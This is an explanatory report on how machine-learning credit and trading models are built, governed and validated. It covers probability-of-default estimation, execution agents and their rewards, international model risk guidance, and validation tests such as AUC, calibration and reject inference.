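# Testing the reliability and the objectives of machine learning models in credit and trading

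## What credit and trading models do, and what an objective is

Lenders use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and on what terms. Trading firms use them to decide what to buy and sell, how quickly, and what prices to quote. In both, a "model" is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, a score or an action. Many of these models are now built with machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the model to past data instead of a person writing the rules.

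People who check credit and trading models worry that a model may do its task badly, or that it may do well at a task other than the one the firm or its customers intended or the law requires. Telling these problems apart takes some knowledge of how a model's output leads to a loan or a trade, because the model is only one part of the system that produces the decision, and the word "objective" is used for several of those parts.

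### From application to loan

Traditional banks assess applications using financial statements, proof of income and credit bureau records, according to conference slides from GLC Europe, while financial technology (fintech) lenders rely on transactions and behaviour. Some of the inputs are unusual. For *The Gendered Algorithm*, Smith (2025) interviewed 25 executives, data scientists and investors at firms that lend through phone apps in low- and middle-income countries. One interviewee said that customers with more than 12 finance apps on their phones were over twice as risky as customers with fewer than five.

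From these data the model estimates a probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a set period, often a year. To fit the model, the lender needs past loans whose outcome it knows. Some of the firms in Smith's interviews had no such history, so they handed out small loans more or less at random and watched who paid them back. The classic method is logistic regression, which adds up the applicant's characteristics x with weights b and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

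PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

An algorithm chooses the weights that give the lowest average "log loss" over the past loans. The loss is −ln(PD) for a borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − PD) for one who repaid. A PD of 2% gives a loss of 0.02 if the borrower repaid and 3.91 if the borrower defaulted. Confident mistakes add the most to the average, which is lowest when the predicted chances match what happens.

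Interest, fees and losses in pounds appear nowhere in that calculation. They enter at the next step, the decision rule, which turns a model's estimate into an approval, a price or an order. A simple rule is to approve any loan with a positive expected profit. Over one period,

expected profit = (1 − PD) × interest − PD × loss given default × principal

where the interest is a sum of money and the loss given default is the share of the principal that the lender fails to recover. Take applicant A, who wants £1,000 for a year at 8%. The PD is 2%, and the lender would lose 60% of the principal on default:

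0.98 × £80 − 0.02 × 0.60 × £1,000 = £78.40 − £12.00 = £66.40

The formula leaves out the lender's borrowing and staff costs and any later business with the customer, but it still gives a cutoff. At 8% interest, the expected profit is zero at a PD of 80/680, or about 11.8%, so a lender that charges everyone 8% should turn down anyone with a higher PD. A lender that varies its rates can instead solve the formula for the break-even rate, PD × loss given default / (1 − PD), which is 1.2% for applicant A and 15% for someone with a PD of 20%.

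A person often makes the final decision on a loan. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which records the banks' own accounts, the models support human decisions, though banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans. The banks also tended to run the new models alongside their older tools, at least at first.

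### From signal to order

Trading involves more steps than credit, and different firms may handle different steps. The first is usually a forecast. A model predicts, for example, that a stock will rise by 0.1% over the next day, and the firm has to convert that signal into a position, the amount to hold. One textbook rule sets the fraction of capital to invest at the forecast return divided by the product of the variance of returns and a number for the firm's risk aversion. If the stock typically moves 2% a day and the risk aversion is 5, the rule gives 0.001 / (5 × 0.0004), or half the capital. If the typical move doubles to 4%, the same forecast justifies only an eighth.

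Execution means trading from the current position to the desired one, and a broker often does this for a client. Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018) described in *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* how their team at JPMorgan approached execution, starting from two extremes. A broker could fill a large order at once, which would push the price against the client. Or it could trade so slowly that it barely affected the price, which would leave the client exposed for hours to the market moving the wrong way. The right speed is between these extremes and depends on how much price impact and market risk the client will tolerate.

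The algorithm then cuts the client's "parent" order into small "child" orders. A passive child order stays in the exchange's order book at a stated price, where another trader may accept it, while an aggressive one takes a price already on offer. Bacoyannis and colleagues point out that an algorithm that reconsiders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, compared with about 40 moves in a game of chess and 200 in Go. A common benchmark for the result is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price across all trades in the market during the period, with larger trades counting for more.

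A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the spread, the gap between its two prices. With a bid of £99.99 and an offer of £100.01, it makes 2 pence on each share it buys and resells. It risks losing money to traders who know more than it does. If someone buys at £100.01 just before news lifts the share to £100.10, the market maker is 9 pence down. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of research on trading rules, traces this account of the spread to models from 1985. It also notes that high-frequency firms, which trade by computer within fractions of a second, had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s.

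A good forecasting model predicts prices accurately. An execution algorithm may not assess whether the trade is a good one, since someone else chose it. A market maker can do well while holding almost nothing by the end of the day.

### Which models firms use, and how widely

Besides logistic regression, the models most used for estimation are gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. Gradient-boosted trees are long sequences of small decision trees ("income below X? more than Y late payments?"), each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Neural networks pass the data through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Both can pick up combinations of characteristics that an analyst would have to add to a logistic regression by hand.

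Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent to choose actions directly. The agent tries actions, usually in a simulated market, and learns which ones bring the highest total reward. This suits execution, where each order changes the situation for the next. The newest systems are large language model (LLM) agents, which use a text-generating model to read information and take actions such as placing orders.

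The newest UK figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% have deployed AI agents and 2% have given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% use or plan to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

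Headline adoption figures are a poor guide to how many banks use AI in lending. The European Banking Authority (EBA) factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) puts the share of EU banks that deploy AI at 92%, but this counts any bank that uses AI to summarise meeting minutes. The ECB's workshop material allows a rougher but more useful estimate. Its ten credit-scoring banks made up about 67% of the large banks that reported having an AI credit-scoring system in live use, which implies around 15 banks, or about one in seven of the roughly 110 that the ECB supervises directly. Even this estimate depends on how AI is defined. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is not yet clear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

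The banks in that small group used conservative technology. Singh and colleagues found that they relied mainly on tree-based models for credit scoring, kept neural networks mostly for detecting fraud, and did not let any model go on learning after deployment. None used generative AI to score borrowers, citing cost, development time and doubts about trustworthiness. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), describes an industry moving quickly from classical machine learning to generative and agentic systems. Lewis Silkin's figures fit that picture for firms as a whole, with generative AI at 56% of the systems that UK firms reported, but deployments are most concentrated in operations and IT. The ECB's workshops took place between May and August 2025, so some banks may have changed their practices since.

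Comparable figures for RL in trading are hard to find. Bacoyannis and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they were already running the second generation of an RL engine for placing orders. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. The two accounts are probably compatible, because choosing how to place a child order is a much narrower power than choosing what to buy. Firms seem to have let models make the first kind of choice long before they considered letting them make the second.

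### Four things called "the objective"

When someone asks what a lending or trading system is "for", the answer can refer to any of the following.

| Sense of "objective" | Lending app | Execution agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective: what the learning algorithm minimises or maximises on its data | Log loss on past repayments | Total reward, for example for beating VWAP |
| Decision rule: how an estimate becomes an approval, a price or an order | Approve if the PD is below a cutoff, or if the expected profit is above one | Place the orders with the highest expected reward, within set limits |
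| The firm's purpose | Profit, often with a mission to serve people without bank accounts | Commission, and clients who return |
| The interests of customers and the law | Affordable loans, no unlawful discrimination | Low cost at a risk the client accepts, orderly markets |

In lending, the training objective and the decision rule can differ even when the model has no errors. Suppose a second applicant also wants £1,000, would pay 20% interest and has a PD of 8%. With the same 60% loss on default, the expected profit is 0.92 × £200 − 0.08 × £600, or £136. That is about twice the expected profit on applicant A, who is a quarter as likely to default. A lender that ranks people by PD therefore prefers applicant A, while one that uses the same PDs to rank them by profit prefers the second applicant.

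Something like this may be happening at the firms Smith studied. All of them had a mission to widen access to credit, but two large ones told her they also score customers on "lifetime value", the revenue expected from interest, fees and future loans minus the cost of winning and serving the customer. A borrower who pays late and incurs fees can score higher on this measure than one who pays on time. Her interviewees reported that women repay better than men but receive fewer and smaller loans. Lifetime value is one possible explanation. Others are that fewer women apply and that the models reward steady formal income. No firm gave Smith the raw data that could separate these causes.

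In the trading case, a client wants to buy 10,000 shares. The price is £100.00 when the order arrives and climbs all day, so the VWAP ends up at £102.00. An agent rewarded for beating VWAP buys steadily and pays £101.80 on average. It earns a good reward of 20 pence a share, but the client has paid £18,000 more than the shares cost when the order arrived. This doesn't prove that the agent traded badly, since buying steadily would have saved the client money on a day of falling prices. But the reward doesn't account for the risk of drifting prices, which the client may have asked the broker to limit. The benchmark also fails in the extreme case, because an agent that made up the whole of the day's volume would match VWAP exactly, however far it had pushed the price.

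Bacoyannis and colleagues wrote that reward in RL only "approximates the true business objective", and that a trade that looks bad at the time can turn out to be excellent by the end of the day. They also noted that an agent does not learn the law from experience. It can learn from losses that some actions are costly, but a forbidden action may lose no money in the data, so engineers have to add the prohibition themselves. Brokers had the underlying problem long before they had learning algorithms. Legal 500 reports that in November 2026 Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made a similar point about AI agents, describing "principal-agent misalignment" as an old risk of delegation.

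### An unreliable model and a reliable model with the wrong objective

Reliability is how dependably a model performs its task on new data, in changed conditions and on repeated runs. Suppose the lender fitted its model on data from good years and applicant A's true PD is now 12%. The loan then goes from an expected profit of £66.40 to an expected loss of £1.60. The lender was pursuing its intended goal, but with a wrong estimate of PD. Comparing predicted and actual defaults would expose the mistake, and newer data might correct it.

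Suppose instead that every PD is accurate, but a lender founded to offer cheap credit to dependable borrowers ranks its applicants by profit. The same comparison would show no error. Retraining on better data would not fix the problem, and might make the ranking the founders would object to follow profit more closely. Someone has to state what the firm wants and then change the target or the rule. An independent validator therefore needs a statement of the model's intended use as well as the model's data.

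The faults can also appear at the same time. On a quiet day, beating VWAP is nearly the same as serving the client, but the two differ when prices trend. Testing only on quiet days would miss the difference, and a broker who first noticed it in a trending market could easily mistake it for a loss of accuracy.

What a system "optimises" can mean two things. The first is an objective written in its code, such as an RL agent's reward or a PD model's loss function, which an engineer can look up. The second is its effective objective, the goal that best accounts for its decisions, even if its documents state a different one. This describes how well the goal fits the decisions and implies nothing about intention. The second meaning is useful for a lender as a whole, which has a score, a cutoff, a table of prices and loan officers who overrule all three, and may have no single quantity that anyone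 set out to maximise. It can also be useful where the code does contain a reward. An agent trained only in rising markets might learn always to buy early, and in a falling market it would then behave as though its goal were to finish buying early.

Bacoyannis and colleagues thought the reverse procedure, inverse reinforcement learning, was promising. It estimates the reward that would make an agent's observed actions close to optimal. Any inference of this kind is limited because different objectives can lead to the same actions. If applicant A's lender charges everyone 8% on loans of the same size and loses the same share on each default, ranking applicants by PD gives the same order as ranking them by expected profit, and no number of approvals will show which ranking the lender uses. An observer can distinguish the two goals only when the lender has to choose between applicants such as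 A and the riskier borrower at 20%.

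## How banks organise the checking of models

A large bank may use many models at once, some from its own teams and some from vendors. Model risk management is the process by which it keeps track of them, checks them and decides which ones its staff may use. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which all supervise banks, jointly issued the main US guidance on this process on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7 from 2011. The OCC sent the same text to national banks with its *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13.

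### One credit model from proposal to retirement

Suppose a US bank with $80 billion in assets has a $2 billion personal loan business. It approves the loans with a logistic regression and wants to switch to gradient-boosted trees, which would estimate each applicant's probability of default (PD) over the next 12 months. The US agencies let banks decide how to divide up the work of checking models, so the job titles here come from *Guideline E-23* (2025), the equivalent guidance from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI).

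The model owner, probably someone in the personal loans business, starts by writing a statement of purpose, such as "estimate the 12-month probability of default of personal loan applicants with at least two years of credit history, for use in approving or declining them". Developers need this statement to choose their data and tests, and the people who check the model will need it later. It also limits what the model is meant for, so if the small-business team later wants to use the model, the bank has to consider whether it suits that team's customers.

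The owner also enters the model in the bank's inventory, and the bank ranks it by materiality, which in the US guidance means exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output. The bank can measure it, here as $2 billion of loans. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and the agencies generally count a model as riskier if the bank uses it to manage financial risk or to meet regulatory requirements. The credit model ranks high on both. A model that chooses which customers receive a newsletter would rank low, and the bank might do little more than list it and watch for a change in its use.

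The agencies treat a model's inherent risk separately from its materiality. Inherent risk grows with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions it makes and the weaknesses in its data. Replacing the regression with boosted trees therefore probably raises the inherent risk, while the materiality stays the same.

The developers then fit the trees and test them, for instance on borrowers the model has not seen and on loans from a later period. Loan managers can help here because they may notice that the model rejects a kind of applicant who usually repays.

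A reviewer who is independent of the developers then validates the model. The US agencies call good checking "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get the faults fixed. An analyst who understands boosted trees perfectly does not meet that standard if the head of lending can ignore their objections. The agencies care more about how rigorous validators' work is than about where validators sit in the organisation.

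Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data. With a logistic regression, they can check whether each weight makes sense. Boosted trees don't have a single weight for each input, and for models like these the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models. If the trees beat the old regression mainly among applicants with short credit histories, the validator would want to know how many such borrowers were in the training data.

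The validator also does outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the trees predict that 3% of borrowers will default, but 4.5% do. If the loans are equal in size and the bank loses 60% of the principal on each default, the extra loss on $2 billion of loans is 0.015 × 0.60 × $2 billion, or $18 million. A gap of that size might lead the bank to adjust, recalibrate or replace the model.

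After considering the validator's findings, the model approver, often a committee, can refuse the model or approve it with limits such as a maximum loan size. Validation generally comes before first use, but the US agencies accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it. In that case they advise the bank to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

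Banks monitor a model for as long as they use it, because products, customers and markets change. If the model starts to underestimate risk, the bank may apply an overlay, a manual correction such as adding one percentage point to every estimated probability of default, until it has a better fix. Canadian institutions will have to keep retired models in the inventory for a period they consider reasonable, while India's central bank has proposed at least ten years.

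### Who can stop the model

The approver can stop a model before launch by withholding approval. Stopping it after launch interrupts lending, and the US agencies do not name an officer with the power to stop a model in use. They require only that people who challenge a model have enough influence "to effect any change".

Amit Das and Suryadip Ghoshal, who run the lending software firm Think360.ai, argue in the Hindustan Times that a bank must decide in advance whose judgement prevails when validators want to restrict a live credit model and the business wants to keep lending. They propose stages of response that run from closer monitoring, through tighter cutoffs and manual review, to suspension of the model. By the time missed payments show that a model is failing, the bank may already have made many bad loans. Das and Ghoshal suggest tracking how often experienced underwriters overrule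 the model, which gives an earlier signal.

They also point out that the power to stop a model is of little use without a fallback. If our bank switches off its boosted trees, it could return to the old regression, provided someone has kept it working. Sending every application to a loan officer might work for a week, but a bank with too few officers would soon be under pressure to turn the suspect model back on.

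### Models whose code the bank cannot see

Many banks would buy such a credit model instead of building it, and the vendor may refuse to show them the code, the training data or the method. The US agencies say the same principles apply, so the bank, or an outside party it hires, should still validate the model and learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance.

A bank can do outcomes analysis without the vendor's code by running its own past applicants through the model and comparing the scores with the repayments. Judging conceptual soundness is harder because the bank must rely largely on the vendor's description. Good results on past applicants may not show, for example, that the model relies on a data source that will disappear next year.

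The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) has proposed stricter terms in its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026). A lender would have to validate a vendor's model itself, even if the vendor provides a certificate. Its contract would have to provide enough technical documentation for this validation and give both the lender and its supervisor audit rights. If the vendor of an AI model still disclosed too little, the lender would have to reduce the risk in other ways, such as by limiting the model's use. A small lender may struggle to get these terms from a large vendor, though a rule that binds every lender would improve its bargaining position.

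### The lighter US approach

Much of this process was familiar to banks before 2026, and the April guidance changed its status and reach more than its content. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. They also say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

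The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) promises no criticism for non-compliance with the guidance "alone". In a footnote to the main text, the agencies keep the power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that a bank skipped validation therefore seems to need further evidence, such as evidence of unsafe lending, before criticising it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

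Supporters of the change say that supervisors came to apply the old guidance in ways its text did not call for. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law, and many people found it too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas. The Consumer Bankers Association, in CBA (2025), had told the White House's science office that inconsistent interpretation by supervisors was a barrier to adopting AI, though it supported the principles themselves. American Banker's opinion piece *regulatory silence on generative ai isnt a license for inaction* argues that SR 11-7 dealt with the risk of using bad models, while its replacement recognises the risk of not using models. In our example, if the boosted trees really are better than the regression, then each month the bank delays using them, it turns down some applicants who would have repaid and accepts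 others who will not.

The argument against the change is that it weakens the validator's position inside the bank. Validation costs money and delays launches. Under the old regime, a validator in a dispute with the head of lending could warn that an examiner might criticise the bank. That warning now carries less weight, and "effective challenge" depends on the validator having some influence. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reported a broader complaint from Senator Elizabeth Warren, who urged the three agencies to withdraw policy updates that curb examiners' enforcement powers. She said the updates would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.

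The guidance is too new for loan losses to show who is right. A lighter approach is probably safer for errors that cost the bank money, because the bank has its own reasons to look for them. It has less reason to look for errors that cost its customers money, even though consumer law still applies.

### Generative AI and agents

The April guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies called "novel and rapidly evolving". Our boosted trees remain in scope because they only produce an estimate. If the bank added a large language model to read applicants' bank statements and recommend a decision, the guidance would not apply to that part, though the agencies would still expect the bank to choose suitable controls for it. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to work this out themselves.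 The same publication also carries the opposing view that the technology changes too fast for any fixed framework.

Unnamed sources told Reuters in June 2026 that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other high-risk areas, and to say whether they had "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October supervisors had moved on to questions about agents, including how banks track an agent's decisions and stop it from exceeding its authority.

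On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, set by an executive order. The framework creates no new requirements, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework applies only to banks that the OCC supervises, so it fills only part of the gap that the three agencies left in April.

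The framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers, mainly by what could go wrong and how freely the system can act. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The language model in our example would therefore probably move up a tier if the bank let it approve loans without a loan officer. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

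Some of the usual checks work poorly on these systems. A language model may give different answers for the same application, whereas a boosted-tree model gives the same probability of default until someone changes it. The vendor may also update a language model without the bank noticing. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the OCC therefore thinks validating a model at a single point in time may not be enough. The OCC also wants human oversight to be real, and a loan officer who has to approve hundreds of recommendations an hour doesn't have time to use their authority to reject them.

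### Britain, Canada and India

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, set out the UK's principles in *SS1/23* (2023). Canada has final guidance that is not yet in force, and India had only a draft when Das and Ghoshal wrote in September 2026.

| Country | Issuer | Status | Who it covers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | Current since April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded |
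| United Kingdom | Bank of England | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Banks, building societies and some investment firms that may use their own models to calculate capital requirements | No exclusion by technology |
| Canada | OSFI | In effect from 1 May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | No exclusion by technology |
| India | RBI | Draft of June 2026, final version pending in September | Banks, non-bank lenders and credit bureaus, among others | Included, with specific controls |

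The PRA narrowed the scope of the UK text after consultation, in the Bank of England's *PS6/23* (2023). The text doesn't cover a fintech lender without approval to use its own capital models, even if the lender uses machine learning for all its lending decisions. The PRA wants covered firms to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, which gives validators someone to take their concerns to.

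According to its *Backgrounder*, OSFI does not ban any modelling technique, but it treats a model's autonomy and its effects on customers as reasons to give it a higher risk rating. The RBI would not let a lender give an important model a low risk rating just because the model is simple. Models in the highest risk tier would need approval from the risk committee of the lender's board, and the RBI also wants a way to override AI models or switch them off.

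The texts also differ on what counts as a model. The US agencies leave out simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The RBI would include any tool that materially affects decisions, such as a spreadsheet that turns a borrower's credit score and collateral into an interest rate. The US approach clearly covers the trees that estimate PD at our bank, but it may not cover the cutoff that turns a PD into a refusal, especially if a manager chose the number by habit. The RBI would treat the cutoff as part of a model too.

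### Does the process test the objective?

The difference in definitions matters because a lender's decision rule often reveals its objective. The lender in the earlier example has accurate PDs but ranks applicants by profit, against its founders' wishes. If its statement of purpose is the one our bank wrote, to estimate a 12-month PD for use in approvals, a validator would pass the model, because the lender ranks applicants after the model has estimated their PDs.

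If the statement had been "help us lend to the applicants most likely to repay", the validator could have tested the model against it. A list of approvals that put risky borrowers at 20% interest ahead of safe ones at 8% would contradict it. The US agencies provide for this kind of test by defining outcomes analysis as a check on performance "relative to model objectives and business use". They also warn that an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. But in both cases the standard is the bank's own stated purpose, so the value of the test depends on how fully the model's owner described that purpose.

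None of this clearly authorises the validator to reject a model's purpose. The US agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a purpose that is bad for customers may be very good for the bank's finances.

The Canadian and Indian texts leave more room than the US guidance to question a model's objective. OSFI wants owners of AI models to consider biased outcomes and negative social and ethical implications when they explain why a model is needed. The owner is usually the person who wants the model, so this is a weak check by itself. The RBI's draft would make lenders document their objectives before development begins and weigh the model's drawbacks, including any unfairness. It would also forbid any model that "harms consumer", but it does not define harm. A lender could state openly that its model is meant to maximise customer lifetime value, including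 late fees. A model that did this accurately could pass validation under the US guidance, but under the Indian draft someone would first have to decide whether the fees were a harm.

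## Testing a credit model before it is used

The bank in the last section wants to replace its logistic regression with boosted trees, and its validator has to judge whether the trees are good enough. Most of the evidence comes from past loans that the developers kept out of the training data.

### Ranking

Validators usually first check whether the model gives risky borrowers higher PDs than safe ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, the validator lowers a PD cutoff from high to low and plots the share of defaulters above it against the share of repayers above it. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher PD than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half.

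Say a model gave five borrowers PDs of 2%, 4%, 7%, 10% and 15%, and the borrowers at 4% and 15% defaulted. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The model ranked the borrower at 15% as riskier than all three repayers, but the one at 4% as riskier than only one. It ordered four of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Many lenders quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1 and is 0.33 here.

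AUC covers every possible cutoff, including those the lender would never use. It can also look too good when defaults are rare. If 100 of 10,000 applicants will default, a cutoff might flag 80 of them along with 5% of everyone else. That is an excellent point on the ROC curve, but 495 of the 575 flagged applicants would have repaid. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) therefore prefers the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who default (14% here), and recall is the share of defaulters that the model flags (80%). But guessing scores higher on this measure where defaults are more common, so scores are hard to compare across portfolios with different default rates.

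### Calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the PDs, so it cannot show that a model's PDs are all wrong by the same factor. For example, suppose five applicants each want £1,000 for a year at 8%, with a 60% loss on default. One model estimates their PDs correctly, and another gives half the correct PD for each. The cutoff for these loans is 11.8% under the earlier profit formula.

| Correct PD | Halved PD | Decision with correct PD | Decision with halved PD | True expected profit if approved |
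|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | Approve | Approve | £66.40 |
| 8% | 4% | Approve | Approve | £25.60 |
| 16% | 8% | Refuse | Approve | −£28.80 |
| 20% | 10% | Refuse | Approve | −£56.00 |
| 30% | 15% | Refuse | Refuse | −£124.00 |

The two models have the same AUC regardless of which applicants default. With the correct PDs, the lender approves two loans and expects to make £92.00. With the halved PDs, it approves four, and the true expected profit drops to £7.20. The error also affects a lender that sets individual rates. It needs to charge 15% to break even on the applicant whose PD is 20%. Using the halved PD, it would calculate a break-even rate of 6.7%, and at that rate it would lose about £67 on average. The error does not harm a lender that approves the two applicants with the lowest PDs out of the five, because both models pick the same two.

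Validators check calibration by sorting loans into bands by PD and comparing predicted with observed defaults in each band. Comparing only the totals can miss errors that cancel out. For example, a model might predict 20, 60 and 100 defaults in three bands of 1,000 loans each, while the bank sees 10, 40 and 130. Both totals are 180, but at 8% interest, the riskiest band looks profitable at its predicted PD of 10% and loses money at the actual 13%. Chance would typically move the count in that band by nine or ten defaults, so a gap of 30 is unlikely to be due to chance. This assumes that defaults are independent, but in a recession many borrowers default together and the counts vary more. Calibration can also differ between groups of borrowers, and an audit of one fintech lender found differences by sex and race.

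A model can rank borrowers well and still be poorly calibrated. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The method with the best average AUC, TabPFN-3, underestimated the default rate in all 14, by 1.42 percentage points on average. An error of that size would mean about $17 million of unexpected losses on our bank's $2 billion of loans. On average, CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, overestimated the default rate by 1.27 points, and logistic regression was almost exactly right.

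Baesens and colleagues consider underestimation less important for approving loans than for measuring a bank's overall risk. That seems right for a lender that approves a fixed share of applicants, but a lender that sets its cutoff by expected profit, as in the table, would approve too many. The usual fix is to fit a simple curve that converts the model's scores into observed default rates and largely preserves the ranking. For the faulty model in the table, the curve would double every PD. Fitting the curve requires a reasonable number of defaults, and how well it works in portfolios with few is an open question.

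### Testing on a later period

A validator who tests the model on a random fifth of the loans is using borrowers from the same years and economy as those in the training data. Cross-validation, which repeats the test on each of the other fifths, has the same weakness. An out-of-time test is closer to how the bank will use the model. The developers might train it on loans granted up to the end of 2023, and the validator would test it on loans from 2024.

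The test data are always somewhat old, because testing a 12-month PD requires 12 months of repayments. The bank can't finish testing on 2024 loans until the end of 2025. Holding back the newest loans also leaves the most relevant data out of training. The bank can retrain on everything after the test, but then it launches a slightly different model from the one it tested. If the developers keep adjusting the model until it does well on the 2024 loans, they have in effect trained it on those loans.

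Passing an out-of-time test is weak evidence if the later period was much like the earlier one, and changes after launch need separate monitoring. But an out-of-time test is still harder than the tests in most published comparisons. Baesens and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation but recommend that future benchmarks include later periods.

### The applicants the lender refused

All of these tests use loans the lender granted. If the old model refused someone, the lender never learns whether that person would have repaid. This selective-labels problem affects training as well as testing, and it matters most when a lender hopes a new model will find good borrowers among the people the old one refused.

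*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the problem directly, using data from Monedo, a lender that made small loans in Spain and had employed several of the researchers. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66% of them fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers it had approved in the usual way. Estimates of a model's AUC from ordinary approved loans typically differed by 0.12 from its AUC on the random sample. In a simulation, a model's bad rate was 1.4% when estimated from approved loans but 21% on new applicants.

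Random approvals are the cleanest remedy because they need few assumptions, mainly that the sample is large enough and that future applicants will resemble it. They are also expensive. If Monedo had made the same 1,967 loans to its usual borrowers, about 530 fewer would have gone bad. At $375 a loan, the average that Kozodoi and colleagues assume in their profit estimates, and a 60% loss on default, the extra defaults would account for about $120,000 in losses. The experiment also harms the borrowers who fall behind. A lender can limit its losses by randomising only among applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff, but it then learns nothing about those further below it.

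Reject inference is cheaper. It uses the lender's records on refused applicants to compensate for not knowing whether they would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models using several versions of this method and tested them on the random sample.

| Method | What it does about refused applicants | What it assumes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Ignores them | Approved borrowers are a good enough guide | 0.798 |
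| Label all as bad | Counts every refusal as a default | The old model never refused a good borrower | 0.668 |
| Hard cutoff | Labels them with a model trained on approved loans | That model also works on refused applicants | 0.803 |
| Parceling | Assigns defaults within score bands, at rates the lender chooses | The lender guesses the extra risk correctly | 0.804 |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them | Recorded data explain who got a loan | 0.804 |
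| Two-step Heckman model | Models approval and repayment together | The link between unrecorded influences on the two has a particular form | 0.803 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only the clearest cases, in several rounds | The confident labels are mostly right | 0.817 |

Most of the methods barely improve on ignoring the refused applicants, and treating them all as defaulters is much worse than ignoring them. Reweighting can't help with kinds of people the lender never approved, because the data include no such borrowers to give more weight to. It also fails if loan officers acted on something they did not record, since two applicants may look identical in the data even though an officer refused one of them for a good reason. The Heckman model is meant for that situation, and in simulations it outperformed bias-aware self-learning when officers overrode more than 20% of the old model's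 decisions. It did badly when the old model explained nearly all approvals.

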